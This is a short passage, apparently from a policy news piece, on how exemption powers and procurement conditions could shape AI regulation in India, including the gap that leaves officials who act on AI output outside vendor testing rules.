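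Exemptions could undo much of an AI law's effect. If MeitY included in the law the DPDP Act's power to exempt whole agencies, the government could exempt the police from the rules that critics most want them to follow.

The government could begin without a law by setting conditions on the AI it buys. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that it would draw up a list of approved companies, which could then bid for departments' AI projects. The government could require every company on the list to test its systems for wrongful exclusion and publish the results. This requirement would apply to suppliers but not to the officials who act on the software's output. That gap could soon affect many more people, because ministries submitted about 762 suggestions after the summit for where and how to apply AI.
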